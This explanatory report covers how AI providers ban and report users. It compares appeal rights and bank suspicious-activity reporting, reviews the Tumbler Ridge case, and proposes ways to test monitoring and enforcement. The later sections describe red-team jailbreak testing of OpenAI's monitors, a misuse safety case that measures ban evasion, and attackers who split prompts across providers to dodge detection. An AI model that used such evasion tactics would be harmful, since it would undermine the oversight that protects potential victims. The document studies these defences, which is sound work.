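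Less is known about the wave of ChatGPT deactivations in November. Users said their accounts had vanished without an email, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), which found no public explanation from OpenAI. Many of those affected had resold or shared access, but some said they had only used their own accounts. Outsiders have only the users' word for what happened, and people who broke the rules have a motive to deny it. The same article describes an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account after 11 days.

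### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give a statement of reasons when they suspend an account because of illegal content or content that breaks their terms. The statement must include the facts, the rule, whether software made or helped make the decision, and how to contest it. Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, must accept complaints for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, which can't be left to software alone.

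Agents fit these categories badly. Someone who publishes a video is clearly using a platform, but someone whose agent reorganises a private folder is not spreading anything to the public. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says only that some aspects of Claude.ai are covered. OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT, its search function, its catalogue of custom chatbots, its developer forum and the video generator Sora, but does not list Codex or the API. A ban for sharing a password or connecting from the wrong country may also fall outside the duty to give reasons, because it does not concern content.

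In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* explains that by January 2027 OpenAI must assess risks to fundamental rights, submit to independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These duties should expose a careless enforcement system to more scrutiny. But the duties to give reasons and hear complaints apply to hosting services and platforms, so the designation does not by itself give a banned ChatGPT user a right of appeal.

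Users of covered platforms can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose decision does not bind the company. One such body, the Appeals Centre, says that in the vast majority of suspension cases the platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content it needs (*Transparency Report*, 2026). This problem would be worse for agents, whose logs are private and often short-lived. If a customer has six months to complain but the provider deletes the log after 30 days, nobody can decide the complaint properly. A provider should therefore keep the evidence behind a ban until the time for appealing has run out.

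The Act also lets platforms stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly file baseless ones. *DSA appeals do they work*, a personal analysis of platforms' own reports, counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, nearly all of them by YouTube. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process. Companies need some protection from automated appeals, but an innocent person who gets no answer will naturally try again, so repetition alone is poor evidence of abuse.

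Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. Losing a chatbot used for recipes probably isn't significant enough, but a freelancer who loses the agent that does half their billable work has a reasonable case.

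This rule still covers a decision that a human has checked only as a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The same reasoning could apply to an AI provider whose staff approve hundreds of bans an hour. However, the GDPR protects individuals, so Belo, as a company, could not have relied on Article 22.

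### Closing a bank account

Bank customers have more protection in some countries. British banks must give at least 90 days' notice and a specific explanation when they close most payment accounts opened on or after 28 April 2026. Exceptions include suspected serious crime and cases where the law forbids an explanation. A customer who disagrees can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to pay compensation.

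The British rules followed a dispute over the politician Nigel Farage, whose account the private bank Coutts decided to close in 2023. Farage made a data-protection request and obtained an internal document showing that the bank had discussed his political views. A law firm's review for the bank's parent company later found that the closure was lawful and mainly for commercial reasons, but criticised how the bank had treated him. Without the document, he would have had little evidence to challenge the decision. An individual in Britain or the EU can make the same kind of request to an AI provider, though the provider may withhold some material.

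American customers have no general right to a reason when a bank closes their deposit account, and most account agreements let the bank do so whenever it chooses. An August 2025 executive order told regulators to stop considering how a customer affects a bank's reputation, and to look for banks that had turned customers away because of their politics or religion. It did not give other customers a way to appeal. In January 2026 Donald Trump sued JPMorgan for $5 billion, alleging that it had closed his accounts for political reasons. The bank denies this and says it closes accounts that create legal or regulatory risk.

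When an institution can't or won't explain why it closed an account, the customer may assume the worst. In cases of what critics call "debanking", a bank that closes an account over suspected money laundering may be legally required to keep its suspicions secret. AI providers usually have no such duty when they issue an ordinary ban, so they have less excuse for sending a notice without an explanation.

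### Losing an agent and losing a bank account

For most people, losing a bank account is much worse than losing an AI account. Someone who loses access to Claude can usually subscribe to ChatGPT the same day. People need a bank account to receive wages and pay rent, and other banks may turn them away if a shared fraud database lists them. That is why EU law entitles legal residents to a basic payment account, subject to money-laundering checks.

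Losing an agent account is more like losing a bank account when the customer is a business. The balance a bank pays out is worth the same anywhere, but an agent's instructions, saved work and connections to other software may be worth little on a competitor's system, even if the customer can export them. The ChatGPT users banned in November complained of losing half-finished projects and material they owed to clients.

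A wrongful ban does less harm if the provider reverses it quickly, so a good appeals process lowers how sure the provider must be before banning an account. In the earlier scoring example, a ban did 100 units of harm to an innocent customer, and the provider had to be 84% sure of misuse before choosing it over a suspension. If every innocent customer appealed and won within a day, cutting the harm to 40, that threshold would fall to 57%. If only half of them did, the average harm would be 70 and the threshold would be 77%. Since so few banned users appeal, a provider shouldn't count on appeals to make up for weak evidence.

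A provider could also reduce the harm of a ban by leaving the customer limited access. The customer could read old sessions, export files, pay outstanding bills and perhaps use a weak chatbot without tools, but not use the agent until the appeal was over. This would be unwise for someone suspected of planning a biological attack, but it would have spared Belo's staff part of their 15 hours.

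## Reporting suspicion to authorities and other providers

When a provider closes an account, the people its holder was targeting still don't know they are in danger, and the holder can sign up with a competitor the same day. To deal with either problem, the provider has to tell someone else, such as the police, the victim or another AI company. US law requires banks to report suspicious customers, but in most cases it lets AI providers decide whether to tell anyone.

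### How a suspicious activity report works

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a transaction of at least $5,000 looks like money laundering. This applies if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction is unusual for the customer and has no apparent lawful purpose. A bank that overlooked obvious signs had "reason to suspect". For other crimes, such as fraud, the threshold is $25,000 if the bank can't identify a suspect, and there is no minimum if the suspect works at the bank.

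The bank has 30 days from detecting the relevant facts to file its report, or 60 if it has no suspect. If the crime needs immediate attention, it must also phone the authorities. It doesn't have to stop the transaction.

Customers generally can't sue a bank for reporting them, even if the report was a mistake. The bank also isn't allowed to tell them about the report, and an employee who deliberately tells them risks up to five years in prison. Secrecy stops a launderer from moving the money before the police act, but it also stops an innocent customer from correcting the report.

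US regulators have been trying to cut needless reporting. When FinCEN (2025) announced its October guidance, a Treasury official said the aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity". According to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*, a bank does not have to record why it decided not to file a report. Orrick points out that the guidance clarifies existing duties without creating new ones. The STREAMLINE Act would go further by doubling the $5,000 reporting threshold. FinCEN's analysis of 2018 reports, described earlier, suggests that this would remove only about a fifth of those reports.

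A British bank commits an offence if it makes a payment that it suspects involves criminal property, unless it first reports its suspicion to the National Crime Agency and asks for consent. If the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank may go ahead. If the agency refuses, the bank must wait up to 31 more days, and a court can extend the delay. An innocent customer may therefore be unable to pay rent for weeks while the bank is forbidden to say why. Since July 2025, banks have been able to make some payments below £3,000 without asking for consent.

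### The "crying wolf" problem

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Előd Takáts, 2011) models what happens when a government fines banks for missing a launderer but not for reporting an innocent customer. Banks then file reports to protect themselves, not because they think the customer is guilty.

Suppose a report costs the bank $100 to file, and the bank pays a fine whenever it turns out to have missed a launderer. The bank saves money by reporting any customer for whom

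probability of guilt × fine > cost of filing

With a fine of $1,000, it reports customers who are more than 10% likely to be guilty. The threshold falls to 1% with a fine of $10,000 and to 0.01% with a fine of $1 million.

Now suppose the bank has 1,000 customers who are each 20% likely to be laundering money, 10,000 who are each 2% likely and 100,000 who are each 0.1% likely. The police can investigate 1,000 reports, which they pick at random because the reports all look alike.

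| Fine | Reports filed | Launderers reported | Launderers the police find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| $10,000 | 11,000 | 400 | About 36 |
| $1 million | 111,000 | 500 | 4 or 5 |

Under the largest fine, the bank reports every launderer, but the police catch almost none of them. If a bank reports everyone, its reports contain no more information than a customer list.

Abolishing the fine wouldn't help. Even with a $400 fine, the bank would report only customers above 25% suspicion, so it would report nobody and have no reason to monitor customers. Takáts suggested moderate fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, if the fine stayed at $10,000 and each report carried a $900 fee, the bank would again report only the 1,000 most suspicious customers.

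Takáts found that US data fitted his model. As penalties increased, reports multiplied, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Prosecutions can fall for other reasons, though, such as investigators moving to terrorism cases after 2001. The model also fits the very low share of reports that police follow up and regulators' decision to remind banks that a deposit just under $10,000 isn't suspicious by itself.

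Mario Gara and colleagues found contrary evidence in Italy, where banks filed more reports after supervisors inspected their money-laundering controls. The additional reports included good ones as well as weak ones, so the pressure had apparently made the banks look harder for suspicious activity.

The model also assumes that investigators pick reports from a pile. US investigators often start with a name and search FinCEN's database for it, so 100,000 reports about other people barely slow them down. Reports about AI misuse could be used either way. Details of a proxy network's payment cards can stay in a database until an investigator needs them, but someone has to read a warning about a planned killing the same day, so needless warnings delay the real ones.

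### What AI providers must report

| Rule | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law on child sexual abuse material | The provider learns of apparent material on its service | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | As soon as reasonably possible |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
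| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model that injures someone | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | A state office | 72 hours |

Only the child-protection rule regularly makes providers report individual users. OpenAI made about 75,000 reports under it in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. The law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it.

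This rule has already produced something like the crying-wolf problem. In 2025 Amazon sent the centre hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected material in data that Amazon had collected to train AI. Amazon had deliberately set its filter to catch too much. The centre said it could not act on the reports because they didn't show where the material had come from.

The other three rules mostly concern the model's role in a disaster. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The theft of login tokens from more than 40 companies, described earlier, would probably fall well short. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property, so the theft might qualify there. The studio behind the fake dating apps would probably not have triggered a report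 under any of these rules.

### What they report by choice

US law allows, but does not require, a communications provider to give the authorities a user's messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and disclosure can't wait. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. At the time, it did not refer users who were at risk of harming only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

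Anthropic is less specific about its threshold and promises only to share findings "when relevant". Neither company has published a threshold for reporting an agent that is attacking someone's computers.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025. The case is the best-documented example of a provider deciding whether to report a user to the police, although it involved a chatbot rather than an agent.

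*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (1130 NewsRadio) reports that OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". The Canadian Press (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that some of the posts described scenarios of gun violence. Human reviewers then considered whether to ban the shooter and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for telling the police required.

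The families suing OpenAI describe the review differently. They claim that two employees who read the account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). If that is true, the reviewers recognised the danger, but the company's threshold, or whoever applied it, prevented the report.

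The word "imminent" probably mattered a good deal. The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so someone looking for imminent planning in June might have found none even though the danger was real. An imminence threshold suits a user who plans to attack tomorrow but works badly for one who spends months working up to violence, even though the police have more time to intervene in the slower case.

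The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered her second account only after her name became public. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, after the shooting.

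### What OpenAI changed, and what the courts are deciding

O'Leary's letter describes looser criteria, which OpenAI had begun to develop before the shooting. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to consider the risk imminent. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. O'Leary says OpenAI would have referred the account under these criteria. The company also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

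Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many accounts would meet the new criteria, and nearly all of their holders will never hurt anyone. This is easy to forget once one account turns out to have deserved a report. Suppose a provider has 50 million users in a country, and five are planning to kill someone. Under a strict rule, reviewers refer 50 users to the police, including two of the five. Under a looser rule, they refer 2,000, including four. For each additional would-be killer referred, the police look into 974 more harmless people. That could be acceptable if the police make a phone call and check gun licences, but not if they send armed officers to the home of a teenager who was writing a horror story.

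Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. OpenAI has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

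OpenAI has also resisted letting others see the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to share them with the province, which is also suing it (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In October, OpenAI went to court to stop the provincial privacy regulator's inquiry (Holliday, 2026, *OpenAI asks court to quash B.C. privacy commissioner’s Tumbler Ridge investigation*).

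On 3 December the California judge ordered that most of the logs be released on 8 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that conversations giving practical guidance on weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. The logs may help show how much OpenAI could have known in June 2025 and how much appeared only on the second account.

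The judge also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. This 1986 law restricts providers from disclosing users' communications and contains the exception for emergencies. The finding came in a dispute over sealing documents, so it doesn't settle the question. But if other courts decide that the Act doesn't cover AI conversations, it would no longer prevent providers from voluntarily giving them to the police outside an emergency.

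### Should the law require a report?

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced four months after the shooting, would not impose such a requirement, but it comes close. A new Digital Safety Commission would publish guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's in June 2025 because it does not require an imminent threat or a plan.

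Operators of large chatbots would have to tell the commission what criteria they use and how many users they have reported, and publish most of this. If a user expresses an intention to kill, the operator would also have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill doesn't require companies to search for harmful content.

Parliament may still amend the Safe Social Media Act. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the committee had one day of testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations.

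Some critics worry more about the penalties than the guidelines. An opinion article in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will give AI companies a strong incentive to be cautious. As introduced, the bill doesn't directly penalise a company for failing to notify the police. However, it lets the government make regulations on how chatbots must handle users who express an intention to kill, and those regulations could include a duty to report.

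Lawsuits can create the imbalance in Takáts's model even without a fine. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits over a report it didn't make, while someone it reports needlessly may never find out, and so may never sue. If the plaintiffs win, a cautious company would refer far more users to the police, who would have to find the dangerous ones among them.

A reporting duty that covers only what a company knows could also penalise the companies that monitor most closely, because those that monitor less have less to report. A provider that offers zero data retention might avoid the duty almost entirely.

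A better law would probably penalise a provider for lacking a competent review process rather than for each dangerous user it missed. It would define a few grave harms, protect honest reports, but not reckless ones, from lawsuits, and require each report to state how confident the reviewer was and why. Police would tell providers which reports had helped, feedback that US banks rarely get. According to the legal clinic CIPPIC, Canadian officials also discussed having independent experts assess flagged conversations before anyone notifies the police. That would filter out weak reports, but it would also let more strangers read private conversations.

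AI providers would find it harder than banks to keep their reports secret. A bank can report a customer and leave the account open, so the customer notices nothing. An AI provider that reports a user will usually ban them too, so the user learns that the provider has noticed something. Bill C-34 would forbid social media companies to mention a police report when they notify users about flagged content, but its chatbot provisions contain no such rule. A provider could reasonably keep a report secret during the police investigation and disclose it later if the police find nothing.

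### A threshold for agents

OpenAI's reviewers had to predict from a teenager's messages whether she would hurt someone. If an agent has broken into a hospital's network, by contrast, the log shows what it has already done, the provider can usually identify the victim, and a quick warning can still limit the damage. The provider therefore mainly needs to know whether the agent had permission and whether the harm is continuing, so "credible and imminent planning" is the wrong test for an agent.

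A bank's dollar threshold would not help much either. Copying one patient's file costs almost nothing and might ruin a life, and nobody can put a price on a stolen password until a thief has used it. A threshold for agents could depend on what the agent did to somebody else:

| What the log shows | Whom the provider tells | Does it name the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent probed an outside system, and permission is unclear | The customer, to ask for proof of permission | – |
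| The agent got into the system or took data | The system's owner | No |
| The owner confirms that it gave no permission, or lives are at risk | The owner and the police | Yes, to the police |

Suppose an agent enters a hospital's records server and starts copying files. The provider stops the session and tells the hospital's head of security which server the agent entered and when. If the hospital replies that it hired a security firm to test its defences, the provider can restore the account after one phone call. If the hospital knows nothing about it, the provider has its strongest evidence of a crime and the hospital can start changing passwords. Asking the hospital settles the question faster than reading more of the log, which may not show who gave permission.

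Warning a victim requires less evidence than reporting a suspect, because a mistaken warning does the customer little harm if it doesn't name them. The warning can also leave out the customer's messages, which reduces the privacy objection and the legal risk if the Stored Communications Act does apply.

A report to the police should distinguish what an account did from who was responsible. In the recruitment agency's case, a provider could say with confidence that an agent uploaded 6,200 people's files to an unknown site, but it would be wrong to name the account's owner as the thief. The same is true when someone uses an API key stolen from a company. A report might say, "This account's agent copied the files. We don't yet know whether the account holder, an intruder or a malicious email caused it."

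Providers could also follow the British consent system and hold an irreversible step while somebody checks it. The British wait of seven working days would be far too long for an agent that finishes its job in an hour. But a provider could pause a large transfer of data until the owner of the data replies, and cancel it if nobody does. An honest customer would lose some time, but much less than through a ban.

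### Sharing between providers

Reporting a banned user to the police doesn't stop that person from moving to another AI company. Under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, US banks that register with FinCEN may share information with one another about customers they suspect of laundering money or financing terrorism. The law protects them from lawsuits over this sharing if they follow its conditions, but they may not share the suspicious activity report (SAR) itself.

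AI companies have no equally specific protection for sharing customers' names. They also compete with one another, so an agreement to refuse the same customers could raise antitrust questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum doesn't publish how often members exchange details of particular accounts.

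Providers have made some of their joint work public. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts linked to five hacking groups connected with China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan political posts, mentioned earlier, was a smaller case. The chikungunya platform split its prompts between Claude and more permissive models, so no single provider saw all of them. Sharing information helps most against offenders who spread their work across companies in this way or switch providers after each ban.

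If providers act on each other's reports, one company's mistake could shut an innocent person out of every major AI service. Suppose five providers each wrongly ban 0.1% of their honest customers, independently of one another. An honest customer who uses all five has practically no chance of losing every account. If each provider automatically copies the others' bans, that chance rises to about 0.5%.

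A provider may keep an account closed even after police clear its owner. In a well-known case from 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a medical appointment. Google's system flagged the photographs as child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. He lost his email, phone number and family photographs, and if Google had automatically shared its suspicion with other providers, he might have lost his accounts there too.

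Banks have some safeguards against wrongly shutting people out. Members of Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, can place a marker against someone's name that makes it hard to open a bank account for up to six years. They need evidence strong enough that they could confidently report the conduct to the police, and the person can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. In Singapore, where large banks share information about risky customers through a platform called COSMIC, the regulator expects a bank to make its own assessment and let the customer explain before it closes an account.

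AI providers could follow the same approach by treating another company's warning as a reason to investigate, never as sufficient grounds for a ban. A company that receives a warning would look for evidence in its own logs, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's tip, and would leave the account alone if it found none. For spam or a minor rule violation, providers could share only technical details, such as the wording of a prompt or the address of a proxy service. They would share names and payment details only when the harm is grave and the finding is well supported.

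Providers that share warnings also need a way to withdraw them. If Anthropic had told four other companies about each of the 42,000 bans it later reversed in the first half of 2026, it would have had to send 168,000 corrections, and a company that missed one might have kept treating an innocent customer as an offender.

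## Testing whether monitoring and sanctions work

The nearly eightfold rise in Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 doesn't show whether people who misused Claude did less harm. To find out, a provider has to measure what offenders do before and after a ban, and how many offenders it never detects.

### Why ban counts are a poor measure of success

Suppose a provider has 4,000 offenders among its customers and bans 1,000 of them, along with 100 innocent people. In the next period its bans rise from 1,100 to 2,100. The table shows three possible reasons.

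| What changed | Offenders | Offenders banned | Innocent customers banned | Offenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first period) | 4,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 3,000 |
| More abuse | 8,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Better detection | 4,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Lower threshold | 4,000 | 1,200 | 900 | 2,800 |

The provider would publish the same total number of bans in all three cases, although only better detection is clearly good news. A fall in bans is just as ambiguous, because the provider may have kept offenders out at sign-up or stopped looking for them.

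The definition of a ban can change too. In August 2025 Anthropic described its bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy. By July 2026 it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. If Anthropic began counting bans for these breaches only recently, part of the increase comes from the wider definition.

A ban count also gives every account equal weight. In one operation that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, the attackers stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Banning an account used in that operation adds no more to the count than banning a spammer's account.

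### More useful measures

| Measure | How a provider could calculate it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before detection | Count the victims, stolen records or lost money up to the restriction | The provider may see only part of the harm |
| Time to restriction | Count the hours from the first harmful act | It leaves out offenders the provider never catches |
| Return rate | Find the share of banned users who open another account within 90 days | It falls if the provider gets worse at recognising them |
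| Wrongful-ban rate | Reinvestigate a random sample of bans | Reviewers may repeat the original mistake |
| Missed offenders | Investigate a random sample of unflagged accounts | A small sample may contain none |

Tests should report time to restriction separately for each kind of harm. Anthropic describes an intruder who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Restricting accounts within a day would be quick enough for most spam but much too slow for an intrusion like that.

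Averages can also make an improvement look like a failure. Suppose a provider catches 90 offenders, each after 2 days. It then introduces a better monitor, which catches 90 more like them and 10 who have been active for 60 days. The average delay rises from 2 days to 7.8, even though the new monitor is catching people the old one missed. The median stays at 2 days, so the provider should publish both figures, along with the number of cases.

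### Searching the accounts that nobody flagged

A provider can look for the offenders its monitors miss by choosing unflagged accounts at random and investigating them thoroughly. If a proportion p of these accounts is harmful, the chance of finding none among 3,000 is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If 1 in 1,000 accounts is an offender, the chance of finding none in a review of 3,000 accounts is about 5%. A provider that reviews 3,000 accounts and finds no offenders can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million accounts would still include about 1,000 offenders.

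The provider in the earlier threshold example had 200 offenders among a million accounts. Even with the monitor switched off, a random sample of 3,000 accounts would have contained no offenders about 55% of the time. A clean sample of this size therefore can't show that the monitor works.

Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 10,000 would require reviewing about 30,000 accounts and finding no offenders. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take 10,000 hours, and thorough investigations would take longer. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every offender they look at. If they recognise only half, the upper bound from 3,000 reviews that find no offenders doubles to about 1 in 500. Customers with zero data retention can't be included in the sample, because the provider has no sessions to read.

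Content platforms also have to estimate how common rare violations are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) combines random sampling with machine-learning scores and has a language model label the sampled items. An AI provider could adapt this method by sampling suspicious accounts more heavily, then correcting the estimate for the heavier sampling.

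For example, the provider could review 1,500 of the 10,000 accounts just below its alert threshold and 1,500 of the other 990,000. If it found three offenders in the first sample, it would estimate that the 10,000 accounts included about 20. If it found none in the second sample, the 990,000 accounts could still include almost 2,000. The provider would learn more about accounts that its monitor rated slightly suspicious but less about the rest, which would include any offender who had evaded the monitor completely.

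### Planting test accounts

Random samples of accounts rarely contain enough offenders to show where enforcement fails. A provider can create its own cases by having authorised testers open accounts and imitate misuse, without telling the reviewers which accounts are tests. The table gives made-up results for 40 such accounts.

| Stage | Accounts that get this far |
|---|---|
| The tester begins the simulated misuse | 40 |
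| The monitor flags a session | 36 |
| The flags trigger an alert | 30 |
| A reviewer opens the alert within two days | 22 |
| The reviewer correctly identifies misuse | 18 |
| The provider restricts the account before the tester finishes | 12 |

The monitor caught 90% of the planted accounts, but the provider stopped only 30% in time. Alerts waiting for a reviewer caused the most failures, so hiring reviewers might help more than improving the monitor. Because the test used only 40 accounts, the true share stopped in time could be from about 18% to 45%, still far below 90%.

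The testers should attack only systems built for the exercise, with invented data and no real victims. A few senior staff need to know which accounts belong to the testers, so they can intervene before anyone reports a tester to the police. The provider should leave the test accounts out of its published ban figures.

Some planted accounts should do harmless work that looks suspicious, such as an authorised security test. Otherwise a provider could get a perfect score by banning everyone. If the provider bans one of these accounts, the tester can appeal and see whether anyone corrects the mistake. Testers whose accounts were rightly banned can try to return under another identity. The provider can then measure how often they succeed, including when its own systems don't recognise them.

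Planted accounts are also limited as a test because they lack the years of ordinary activity that a hijacked customer account would have, and because testers can only imitate attacks they have thought of. A provider that does well on these tests may still miss a new kind of attack.

### What testing a monitor leaves out

The hired testers described earlier spent 3,526 hours in total testing GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor. They and the UK AI Security Institute found gaps in it, and OpenAI concluded that the monitor still needed strengthening against deliberate attacks.

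The average effort is a poor measure of how long the best attackers need. The hired testers averaged 229 hours for each universal jailbreak they found, while the institute needed about ten. OpenAI also noticed that more skilled teams succeeded sooner. A provider should therefore report how quickly its best testers succeeded as well as the total hours, because a large total can include many hours from people who found nothing.

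Results may have improved since then. Four private companies tested the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, with more information about blocked requests than customers get. According to OpenAI, none found a jailbreak that met the company's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

These exercises tested whether OpenAI would block harmful content, but not what it would do about the account responsible. A hired tester can keep trying after 50 blocked requests, whereas a customer might be banned after ten. Testing only the monitor can therefore make attackers look more successful than they would be. It can also make the whole system look safer than it is if alerts wait a week for review or banned users return within an hour.

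OpenAI judged the remaining risk from GPT-5.3-Codex acceptable partly because users who got past the safeguards would still face detection and enforcement. The model's system card describes warnings, restrictions and bans but gives no test results for them. The card for GPT-6 Astra describes a more detailed set of penalties, also without results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how quickly OpenAI restricts an account or how often restricted users return.

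### Measuring what a ban costs an attacker

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to include bans in the assessment. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice with a long and dangerous project, such as developing a pathogen.

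The developer runs two tests. In the main one, testers try to get the assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests. The developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. In the other test, the ban evaluation, different testers try to get past the identity checks and open new accounts, which shows how large the penalty should be. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

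The developer then adds the time spent evading safeguards to the time the project would have taken anyway:

total time = requests needed ÷ requests used per day + time spent evading safeguards

Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use two a day, so the project takes 50 days with an unprotected model. Finding jailbreaks adds four days. The developer bans the attacker six times, and each new account takes three days to set up, which adds another 18. The project now takes 72 days, and some attackers will give up before then.

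The next table continues this invented example. It assumes that one in ten attackers who get all the answers succeeds, and that there would be 0.1 successful attacks a year without the assistant.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers a year who persist | Successful attacks a year | Increase due to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 50 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Safeguards, three days to replace an account | 72 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
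| Safeguards, one hour to replace an account | About 54 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If the developer's limit is an increase of 0.25 successful attacks a year, the assistant passes when getting a new account takes three days and fails when it takes an hour, even though the monitor is equally good in both cases. The full model uses smooth curves instead of a single deadline and multiplies the number of successes by the expected damage, but the reasoning is the same.

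Safeguards can also get worse after launch. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all of them. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that could respond within one month would have time to fix the problem or restrict access. They also want testing to continue after launch, with testers allowed to look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as real attackers would.

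### What would break the safety case

The argument depends heavily on the attacker being a novice with less than $30,000. The testers have to be at least as capable as the people they imitate, so Clymer and colleagues recommend paying them for success and not giving them shares in the company. Even well-paid testers would poorly imitate the distillation networks, which lost almost no time when a provider banned one of their accounts.

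The estimated delay from a ban may be wrong even for a novice. The hypothetical developer makes new accounts hard to open by using strong identity checks, such as the US government's Login.gov service, but real providers ask only some users for documents. If novices can buy verified accounts, the delay could fall from three days to an hour, and the developer would be relying on experts' guesses about a black market.

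The model also treats each attempt as independent, but a new reseller or a jailbreak posted online could make misuse easier for every attacker at once. The model further assumes that attackers send the same requests they would send to an unprotected model. An attacker who splits the project into harmless-looking parts, or takes the most suspicious questions to another provider, may trigger far fewer bans than the testers did.

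The biggest problem with agents is how quickly they can do harm. The intruder who took over a company's cloud systems in three hours would have finished long before a developer completed a one-month response, and perhaps before the first ban. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't work for threats this fast, and leave them as an open question. For these threats, a provider would do better to measure whether it stops the harmful step.

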